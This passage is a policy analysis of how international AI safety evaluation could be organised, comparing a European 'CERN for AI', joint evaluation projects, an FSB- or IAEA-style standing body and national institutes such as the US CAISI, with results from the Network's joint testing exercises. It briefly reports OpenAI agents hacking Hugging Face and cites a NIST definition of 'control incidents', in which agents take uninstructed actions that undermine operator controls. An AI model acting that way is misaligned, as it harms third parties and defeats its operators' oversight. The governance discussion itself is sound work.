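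This choice gives up some of what distinguished the original CERN. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens lead CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories. In their Science|Business viewpoint, *The European Commission is playing with words*, they attribute CERN's success partly to its treaty, its purely public funding and its independence from any single organisation, including the Commission. The Centre's version would be an EU body with private funders. That should make it quicker to start, but Canada or Britain would join an institution under EU law rather than found one on equal legal terms.

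### Adding a developer or merging the existing ones

The Centre's project would be one more developer alongside the American and Chinese companies. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, instead proposes merging frontier efforts into a single civilian project that brings countries and companies together. He wants it to be highly secure, safe and transparent, and admits that the idea is far from ready for governments to adopt.

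In his 2024 paper on an inspection agency, Belfield also proposes a joint development project, in which the United States and its allies would form a public-private partnership to carry out frontier training runs. He argues the project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than development led by big technology companies or individual states. It would rely on American leadership, whereas the Centre wants to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

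The number of developers matters because one of the main safety arguments for a joint project works only if the project replaces others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that consolidating a significant share of frontier development could make it more efficient to keep that development safe. This could be true if each additional developer brings large safety and security risks, such as another set of model parameters for thieves to target. On that assumption, Brundage's merger would reduce risk, but a new European developer would increase it unless its research made other developers safer.

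The merged versions would also make access to models much easier, because the companies with the most capable models would be inside the project. An "Airbus for AI" or the Centre's project would still need those companies' permission to test their models. But the companies have more to lose from a merger than from a testing agreement. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that even Mistral, a French developer which it describes as already generations behind, would resist joining a frontier consortium. The designs that would do the most to address access and competition are therefore the hardest to set up.

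### What a project limited to evaluation would need

A joint project could work on AI safety without building frontier models. The closest proposal is the AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which would mainly conduct research. It would have substantial computing power, engineers, and access to models through agreements with leading developers. It would not have to be an intergovernmental body, and the paper recommends that it draw on experts in companies and civil society. An evaluation body would need much the same resources, plus a secure place to keep test questions and unreleased models.

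A joint project would need far less money than a frontier developer. For illustration, a project with 2,000 superchips and 300 staff would, at the Centre's prices, cost about €245 million for equipment, including buildings and connections, and €450 million for staff over three years. Electricity would bring the total to a little over €700 million, about 2% of the Centre's plan. That is about €235 million a year, roughly three times the yearly budget of Britain's AISI. Several middle powers could pay for it together without a new EU institution.

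The project might not need its own data centre either. In early 2025, EU rules allowed about €400 million of computing investment for a single AI Factory, one of the Union's publicly supported AI computing sites. That was enough for about 5,000 superchips. Members could rent part of such a site, though a developer would probably object to placing an unreleased model on machines shared with startups and universities. If the developer instead let evaluators query the model on its own servers, the project would need fewer chips but depend more on the developer's cooperation.

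A much smaller office could do useful work without a laboratory. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes about 14 resident scholars, with a budget of roughly $12 million a year, to develop concepts for AI governance. They could help governments decide how to respond to a worrying test result, but they couldn't run large tests.

The case for scale is therefore weaker for evaluation, but part of it still holds. Ten states could save money by sharing secure laboratories and sets of biology questions instead of each building and writing their own. They could also share the machines for testing agents. None of this requires enough chips to train a frontier model.

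The scarcity of good evaluators is at least as strong an argument for a joint project. An institute with three specialists in biological risk may lose most of its knowledge of the subject if two of them leave. A larger team would be more resilient and could cover more types of risk. Because it could not offer researchers the chance to train the largest models, it would have to attract them with early access to other developers' models and influence over government decisions. It can offer neither until governments and companies agree.

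The argument about learning by building becomes the weakest of the four. An evaluation project could partly make up for this by hiring former developers and training small models. It could also offer dual appointments to researchers from leading labs, an arrangement that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests for joint safety research. Those researchers would bring recent experience but would have a conflict of interest when the project tested their employer's model.

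Members would lose less by leaving an evaluation project than by leaving the Centre's project, because they would have invested less. On the other hand, an evaluation project would not sell models. The Centre plans to license some of its models to companies, and it might serve the most dangerous ones to customers itself. It would then compete with the companies whose unreleased models European governments most want to inspect. Those companies would have a reason not to show it their models, even though governments would own it.

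### Is a joint project a distraction?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that no realistic version of the project would help much. Governments might fund a new European lab, but it would remain two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they paused. Its author would support a merger of those companies combined with a pause, but doesn't expect it to happen. The argument rests on the premise that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will rather than research.

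Juijn and colleagues want Europe to explore neglected methods that might produce more trustworthy systems, rather than compete with American companies on the methods those companies already use. This is the Centre's answer to the claim that a new lab would always be behind. The Centre adds that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively modest resources, has shown that the richest developer does not always win.

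This reply supports trying but weakens the case for spending €30 billion. If a new entrant can succeed with better ideas and fewer chips, Europe might do better to fund several smaller teams. If Europe needs 200,000 superchips to be taken seriously, it has to compete on spending after all. Pataki and Reddel warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will become more expensive the longer the EU waits. Rising costs are a reason to start quickly, but they also mean that years of negotiation could leave members with a facility too small for its original purpose.

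A joint developer would also take money and top engineers that a government could use in its own institute, and the new lab may still not help that government find out what an American model can do. For a middle power mainly worried about the safety of imported models, this seems a stronger objection than the risk of failure. The Centre would answer that Europe also needs the economic benefits and greater independence from foreign suppliers. Those may be good reasons to build a lab, but voters and ministers should judge it as industrial policy rather than as a way to pay for evaluation.

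*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that joint safety research might also spread dual-use technology and give leading labs an excuse to do less safety work of their own. It recommends involving researchers from those labs, limiting membership and protecting information carefully. These precautions do more to prevent leaks than to keep labs from cutting back, because a lab could send researchers to a joint project and still shrink its own safety team.

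An evaluation-only project avoids most of these problems, but the LessWrong post also objects that a centre without power over developers does not change their incentives. This is true of the centre on its own. But an enforcer needs evidence that a model has crossed a limit, and governments still lack agreed tests for several of the most dangerous capabilities. The post argues that political agreement can come before technical detail, as it did when the EU passed its AI Act without defining every threshold. It therefore proposes a treaty that sets red lines for AI, followed by an international agency to verify that states and companies respect them.

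## The case for a standing international body

Supporters want a standing international body mainly for jobs that governments do badly through occasional meetings, such as keeping records of accidents and deciding who has to act after one. It wouldn't need to train models, and it might not even need a laboratory.

### What a permanent body could do

It is currently unclear who is responsible for a dangerous AI incident that crosses borders. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, many members said the Council's work shouldn't impinge on that of other UN agencies already dealing with the subject. A former G20 negotiator, writing about the meeting in IPS Journal, complains that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". Giving a standing body a mandate would at least settle which office a government should call.

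A permanent office could also keep records. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed such incidents with foreign counterparts and with OpenAI's chief executive, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Other ministers may well have made similar calls. A secretariat could question the company once, share the answers with every member, and compare the case with earlier ones. The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, wants regulators to learn from near misses as well. Companies have little reason to publicise near misses, so somebody would have to ask for them regularly.

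The body's most distinctive job would be to call states together when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold. Suppose the members set the threshold at a model completing a specified cyberattack without human help. A national institute sees this in a test and tells the secretariat, which must summon every member within a fixed number of days. No government has to decide whether to embarrass an ally by raising the alarm, because they all accepted the rule before they knew whose company it would affect. The Network's coordinator could also propose a meeting, but its published role doesn't oblige anyone to attend.

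Finally, a standing body can outlast a change of government. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, dates from 2009 and has already outlasted several. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. American officials still use existing bodies, however. Two months earlier, in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told an FSB event that an FSB report on how financial firms should use AI would be an American contribution to the G20.

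A permanent body cannot stop a government from leaving an agreement, but it will still be there if a later government wants to rejoin. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, brokered a 15% minimum corporate tax in 2021, and President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told Bloomberg that it would make sense to create a technology stability board modelled on the FSB, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA*. Carney became the FSB's chair in 2011. Eight days after his remarks, Solomon said the proposed board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do.

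These two descriptions don't fit together easily. National supervisors, not the FSB, examine banks, and the FSB helps them agree on what to look for. A board that copied the FSB would therefore leave model testing to the national institutes. If Solomon's version is right, the board would look more like an evaluation-only joint project. Neither statement explains how the board would get access to an unreleased model.

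The leaders of Finland and Norway launched another proposal on 21 September, with 22 signatories who included Carney but nobody from the United States or China. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
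- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

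The Call's wording is more cautious than its title. The first demand is for mandatory testing but is addressed to companies, which can't impose a legal duty on themselves. Governments could impose one, but the second demand doesn't include this. In the third, "explore" commits states only to talks, and "enable verification" could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a checklist. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call neither creates an agency nor specifies the thresholds that would trigger intervention.

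Its sponsors seem to want a substantial institution. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the same day.

In October about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for containment standards and an incident registry. Containment means keeping an AI system inside a restricted environment so that it can't reach outside computers. Their request is narrower than the other two and probably the easiest to grant. A basic registry needs a reporting form, a secure database and a few staff. Containment standards would also help the national institutes, which have to contain the capable agents they test.

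By early December 2026, none of these proposals had led to a new institution. When a reporter asked Solomon on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's funding of safety research (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Carney raised AI oversight again at a summit in China in November, but the Canadian account of his meeting there with President Xi included no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

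The next opportunity is Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November of that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public. These overlap substantially with the Call, but they don't include a new institution. AISI plans to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

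Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact would take and that Burnham will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami. He does have an encouraging precedent. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board at its 2009 London summit under Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the group.

### Two models from finance and nuclear power

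The two institutions that leaders have cited as models have little in common beyond being permanent.

| | Financial Stability Board | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | G20 summit in London, April 2009 | President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, December 1953 |
| Time to set up | Under seven months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers | Just over three and a half years from the speech to a statute in force |
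| Legal basis | A charter that creates no legal rights or obligations | A treaty, plus a safeguards agreement with each inspected state |
| Secretariat | A few dozen staff, hosted by the Bank for International Settlements in Basel | About 2,500 staff, mostly in Vienna |
| Decisions | Consensus | Votes of a 35-member board |
| Checks on members | Peer review by other members | Inspections by the agency's own staff |
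| Response to a breach | Published findings and peer pressure | Report to all members and the UN Security Council |

The Financial Stability Board started quickly partly because the G20 formed it by enlarging and renaming the Financial Stability Forum. The G7 had founded the Forum in 1999, and it already had members, a chair and a host. An AI board could start from the Network in the same way.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) mostly writes standards and checks whether members follow them. Groups of national officials draft a text, the secretariat publishes it for comment, and the members adopt it by consensus. In a peer review, officials from other countries send a questionnaire to the authorities concerned, write a draft with the secretariat's help, discuss it with the full group and publish recommendations. A country that ignores the recommendations may be embarrassed, but the FSB can't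 fine it or overrule its regulators.

When findings require consensus, a country under review can try to soften them. The technical body for the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approves country assessments under a "consensus-minus-one" rule, so one country's objection is not enough to block a report. The article in IPS Journal presents that body as an example for AI. The rule would be a simple improvement on the FSB's design.

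One of the FSB's clearest successes is a global system of codes that identify organisations. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, banks and regulators struggled to work out who owed what to its many subsidiaries, partly because firms had no common way to identify them. The G20 asked the FSB to lead the work on the system, and the FSB established a foundation to administer it, as WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman* notes. The codes spread because national authorities wrote them into their own rules. From 2018, for example, EU law required investment firms to obtain a corporate client's code before carrying out many kinds of trade for it. More than two million organisations now have one. An AI body could create similar codes for models, so that two governments reporting an incident could tell whether they were describing the same version of the same system.

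The FSB did less well with failing banks. In 2011 it adopted standards meant to let authorities wind up a huge bank without exposing taxpayers to losses, and Switzerland prepared a plan for Credit Suisse under them. But when customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, the Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees. The FSB later concluded that its framework was still sound, but it had no way to make a member use it in an emergency. A government might also abandon an agreed plan for a dangerous AI model at the last moment, particularly if the developer were one of the country's largest companies.

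The International Atomic Energy Agency took longer to set up because states had to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Its inspections depend mainly on separate safeguards agreements. Under the usual agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of where it goes. Inspectors compare those accounts with what they count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. If the figures don't match and the state can't explain why, the inspectors tell the director general, who informs the board. The board can then find the state in breach and report it to the Security Council.

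The system worked well in South Africa, which secretly dismantled six nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its president disclosed the programme two years later. The government wanted the world to believe that the programme had ended, and it cooperated fully with inspectors, who went through the production records, visited the former weapons sites and found no reason to doubt the claim.

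After the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had accepted inspections, had hidden a large programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site they had visited regularly. Before the war, they had checked the material Iraq declared and in practice rarely looked elsewhere. The IAEA's members took until 1997 to agree on a model protocol that gave inspectors wider access, and each state still had to accept it separately. An AI body that tested only the models developers submitted could likewise miss a more capable model that a company was using internally without telling anyone.

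### What would take the place of banks and uranium?

The FSB can manage without powers of its own because its members have many. A bank supervisor can demand a bank's records, make it hold more capital and, in the worst case, take away its licence. When the FSB agrees on a standard, its members can enforce it in their own countries.

The article in IPS Journal argues that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, works because it brings together officials with roughly the same responsibilities, and that AI has few such officials. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and according to the article, none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, warned G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that many countries had no protocols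 for managing the release of advanced models. Even if the technology stability board agreed on a good standard, the Network's members, apart from the EU, would probably have nobody to enforce it.

This is a serious problem for Carney's analogy, though governments could fix it by passing laws at home. Those laws could differ, since the OECD accepts different legal approaches in its anti-bribery work as long as they produce comparable results, and an AI board could do the same. But if the board is set up before those laws pass, it will spend its early years advising institutes that can only pass the advice on to companies.

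In the IAEA analogy, advanced AI chips usually take the place of nuclear material. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Belfield argues that their supply chain is even more concentrated than that of nuclear technology. Each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. An agency could plausibly track where large numbers of chips are.

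A standing international body would learn much less from counting chips than a nuclear inspector learns from measuring uranium. Nuclear accounting works because material doesn't multiply. If a plant receives 100 kilograms and can account for only 90, 10 are missing. A developer can copy a trained model any number of times, and the chips that trained it look the same afterwards. Counting chips can show an inspector where a frontier model might have been trained, but not how many copies exist or who has them.

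The danger threshold is also harder to set for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, and the physics doesn't change. For AI, Belfield describes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) during training, above which a model gets more scrutiny. He expects governments to raise it over time so that it still covers only a few systems. But as developers find better methods, they can build models with the same dangerous skill using less computing, so a threshold meant to catch that skill would have to be lowered.

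Governments base thresholds on computing power because they can estimate it before training begins, whereas they often learn what a model can do only once it exists. The Call for Control refers instead to capability thresholds, which are closer to what people worry about. Somebody has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed one, so an IAEA for AI would still rely on evaluation, and on the national institutes that do it, even if it had a perfect register of chips.

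The nuclear analogy also has a political problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not require them to accept the full inspections that other members must accept. Most frontier AI developers are in those two countries, so an AI agency with the same exemption would mostly inspect countries with few such developers.

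### Can a body without powers do more than advise?

Critics can accept that a standing body would be useful for keeping records and holding meetings, and still ask why an American developer should care what a secretariat in Basel or Vienna thinks. Without access to unreleased models, the body will know less than the companies it advises, and those companies can ignore its advice if it has no power to penalize them.

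Even the IAEA has struggled with the second problem. In 1992 its inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, but the states backing the agency could not agree on how to respond. After North Korea refused a special inspection, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged North Korea to comply but did not impose sanctions at that point. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

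Referral to the Security Council would be even weaker for AI, because either the United States or China could veto a resolution against itself or its companies. Trump has told the UN that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A new agency would therefore need another source of pressure.

Its members could provide that pressure through their own rules, as they did with the FSB's company codes. Bailey seems to have something like this in mind. He told a British audience that regulation was not the right place to start, but that more formal rules might emerge once testing had shown where regulators could usefully step in. As FSB chair, he intends to push for international testing and access to advanced models, according to Lebanon24's *مثل تربية الأطفال... رئيس بنك إنكلترا يدعو إلى وضع حدود للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Financial regulators also have some influence that AI institutes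 lack. They could tell banks not to use a model for critical work unless an independent institute had tested it. The developer could still refuse the test, but it would lose valuable customers.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) could do only part of the work of an international AI safety body, because its job is to protect the financial system. The AI practices it proposed in June 2026 are a toolkit for banks and other financial firms, and the FSB did not design them to tackle frontier-model risks directly, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). A bank regulator would have no obvious reason to care whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

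The Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is a more useful example from finance. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere respond by checking transactions with those countries more carefully or avoiding them. The listed countries lose business, so many change their laws to get off the list. An AI body could publish a similar list of developers that refuse independent evaluation, and its members could agree not to buy from them.

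That would work only if the members bought enough AI services to matter and were willing to go without the best models for a while. A developer might withhold its next model from them. The objection is therefore strongest against the version of the technology stability board that Solomon described, because a body can't evaluate a model before release unless the developer or its government lets it. It is much weaker against the scientists' registry, because public reports, members' own investigations and victims such as Hugging Face could supply many of the entries even if the developers didn't cooperate.

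## The case for keeping evaluation in national hands

A new international body would have to negotiate for access to unreleased models, but the US government already has it. The case for the fourth design, which leaves evaluation with each state, rests on four claims:

- The most sensitive tests use secret knowledge.
- Developers deal more readily with their own government.
- Shared bodies can turn into regulators that no electorate chose.
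- Details of a company's models could reach its competitors or a rival state.

### How the US institute works

On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". It would also examine adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system.

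The change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggests. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from an American advocacy group, describes it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. CAISI stayed inside NIST. It also kept the institute's August 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, though it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*.

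In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do other research with the companies. It tells developers what it finds, and they decide whether to change anything.

When developers supply a model without its usual safeguards, testers can compare it with the version the public will use to see how much of its safety depends on those safeguards. The 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by then are good evidence that developers hand over their models, but the announcement doesn't list the models tested, the length of access or the findings. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the government did not disclose the terms of the agreements either.

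### Secret knowledge

Suppose a tester asks a model how to solve a problem in nuclear weapon design. Whoever grades the answer has to know the correct one, which may be a state secret. The question may be sensitive too, because it reveals which step the government thinks a weapon builder would find hard.

The US institute chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which helps it with such tests. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members included the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part. The agencies develop tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming,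 in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The agreements with developers allow some of this work to take place in classified environments.

A shared body would struggle to match the tests the United States can run alone. Its staff would need security clearances from several governments, and each government would decide which secrets to contribute to the tests. If members held back their best material, the shared tests would be weaker than the American ones.

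Secrecy is a strong argument for national evaluation, but it applies to only some of the work. A private company, Scale AI, built the chemistry test with the institute, and CAISI's own mission was to lead "unclassified" evaluations. Close allies also already share secrets. The United States and Britain have exchanged nuclear weapon design information under a 1958 agreement. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep the nuclear tests and some of the cyber tests within a very small group of states, but a much weaker reason for each state to do everything alone.

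### Developers and their competitors

A developer that hands over a model without safeguards takes a risk, because anyone who stole that copy would get the dangerous version, so it will want as few people as possible to have access. It will probably also prefer an institute that works under laws its lawyers know and belongs to a government it already deals with.

American developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies are considering buying. In News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, Microsoft's responsible AI chief, Natasha Crampton, gives a more technical reason for working with the institute, saying that its scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

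Developers tend to prefer working with their own government, but they also work with others. London-based Google DeepMind signed with CAISI, though its parent company is American. Britain's AISI has tested American models by agreement, including Claude Mythos, but some models have not reached British testers.

Developers may worry that a shared body would help their competitors. An institute that tests a model before release may learn when the company plans to launch it, where it is weak and how far ahead of other models it is. France belongs to the Network and is home to Mistral, which competes with the American companies. A French official who knew that a much better American model was two months away could help Mistral without leaking anything, because that knowledge might change the official's advice. If a shared body also admitted China, the United States would be showing its companies'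 models to the country it regards as its main rival.

Other governments can say the same about the US institute. Its mission includes assessing the state of international AI competition, so a French developer might reasonably hesitate to show it an unreleased model. If every government reasoned this way, each would test only its own companies' models before release, and most would have nothing to test.

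Better tools might reduce the problem. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways for outsiders to study private data without getting a copy. If these methods work for frontier models, a developer could have its model evaluated without sharing the parameters. But the evaluator would still learn what the model can do, which may be what a competitor most wants to know.

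### Who answers for the results

A shared body could gradually become a regulator by the route Belfield recommends. Once its members wrote an agreed limit into their laws, developers would have to meet it to sell in any of those countries. American voters could not directly remove the officials who chose the limit. If a national institute makes a bad decision, voters can at least vote against the government responsible for it.

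The US elections of November 2026 show how voters can influence AI oversight through a national legislature. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and have promised to investigate AI companies, including how they disclose safety incidents. Congressional committees can summon officials and demand documents. An international secretariat would answer mainly to delegates from its member governments, which puts it a step further from voters.

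But voters need to know what their government's institute is doing, and in 2026 the US institute became harder to follow. Besides the halt in its safety reports, in April it lost a director who had been in the job for only days. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the institute, and that staff were now supposed to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the institute more attention and money. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion.

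The arguments from secrecy and accountability therefore conflict, because the more the institute's work depends on classified tests and confidential agreements, the less voters can judge it. Congress could partly solve this by examining the results in closed session and publishing its conclusions, as it sometimes does with intelligence agencies' work. Until it does, American accountability for these tests will depend heavily on what the executive chooses to reveal.

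The argument also applies only to American voters. A Canadian hospital that uses an American model is affected by the American decision to release it, but Canadians have no vote in that decision. Canada's government can restrict the model domestically, but it may not know that it needs to.

### Refusing an authority while cooperating on methods

President Trump put the American position most bluntly at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when he rejected global AI rules as a "globalist scheme". He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he thinks were exaggerated, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he also rejected global government and defended national sovereignty.

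The US institute, CAISI, has done a good deal of international work on AI testing. It hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and its draft on automated testing became the basis for the Network's July guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network. It says that CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests there.

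An institute can ignore Network guidance it dislikes, but a state that loses a vote in a body with authority has to comply or break its commitment. The US government has repeatedly accepted the first arrangement and rejects the second. This position is consistent and fairly advantageous, since other countries' evaluators may adopt American methods while the United States remains free to do as it likes.

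Even some cooperation with China is compatible with keeping evaluation in national hands. In the week of Trump's speech, the US and Chinese governments were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI with each other. It would let each government warn the other about an incident without giving either a say over the other's companies.

In practice, technical and regulatory work overlap. The US institute is supposed to protect American technology from foreign regulation, so if the EU's AI Office began to judge American companies' tests by the Network's guidance, the institute would have a reason to keep the next version vague. It can also stay away, as it did from the Network's third joint testing exercise.

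Japan holds a milder view. In her statement on President Macron's meeting of 9 November 2026, which the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp published in full, Prime Minister Takaichi accepted that states may supervise models differently. She also said that the dangers of frontier AI, including loss of control, cross borders and require countries to work together. She said Japan would use its AI Safety Institute's knowledge to deepen cooperation on risk assessment and information-sharing.

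Japan then stayed out of the document the meeting produced. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government was still considering its response and that it was too early to prejudge any particular approach. Unlike Trump, Takaichi wants governments to discuss supervision internationally. She called for wider use of the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework for AI governance that the G7 launched under Japanese leadership in 2023, and she hopes to host an AI summit soon. Her position shows that a government can take the risks seriously, want more cooperation and still be reluctant to commit to one system of oversight.

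### States without developers

Under this design, states without a frontier developer would depend on another government, usually the American one, to warn them of any danger before a model's release. That government would choose which tests to run, when to share the results and how much to withhold.

Supporters can reply that a state doesn't need access to a model to benefit from a test of it. Suppose the US institute finds that an unreleased model completes a certain kind of cyberattack in three out of ten attempts. It could tell the Kenyan government the result without sharing the model or the test, and Kenyan banks could strengthen their defences before the release. Such a warning would have been useful in spring 2026, when Mythos worried governments, banks and utility companies.

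Some sharing of this kind already happens. The US institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and published its findings, though it needed no confidential agreement because the model was open-weight. The document from Macron's meeting would go further by putting non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but Libnanews notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

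The institute also shares what it has learned from testing. On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, together with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's controls. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting. Any government can adopt this definition, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare.

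The reply is right that states can share results without sharing access, but it gives other states no assurance that they will receive those results. When the US institute stopped publishing its safety reports, the decision affected foreign governments as well as American voters. A directory limited to non-sensitive results would also leave out much of what a government needs to prepare for a biological attack.

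The receiving state also has to take the results on trust. It can repeat some of the tests once the model is public, and if the scores match over several releases, it has a reason to believe the next results. But it can't repeat a test on a version without safeguards, because the developer doesn't release that version. Kenya, for example, also couldn't rely on an American institute to check whether a model's safeguards hold in Swahili. It would need its own testers for that, though they could use the released model.

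## What the joint testing exercises achieved

Kenya's institute has helped to test AI safeguards in Swahili through the Network, which published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The organisers wanted to improve test methods rather than rank models, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. The scores are mainly useful for what the institutes learned by comparing them.

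| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for cybersecurity | Two unnamed models in each half |
| Tests | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language; two cybersecurity benchmarks | 156 tasks per language; two cybersecurity benchmarks |
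| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran models | The three leads | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

### The pilot

The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, in time for the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so they didn't need the developer's permission. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they chose three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU compares a model's performance in fourteen languages. The institutes knew GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy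 to tell the best models apart, but they mainly wanted to practise working together.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Instructions on SQuAD2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, no examples; model reasons step by step |

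(The F1 score gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.)

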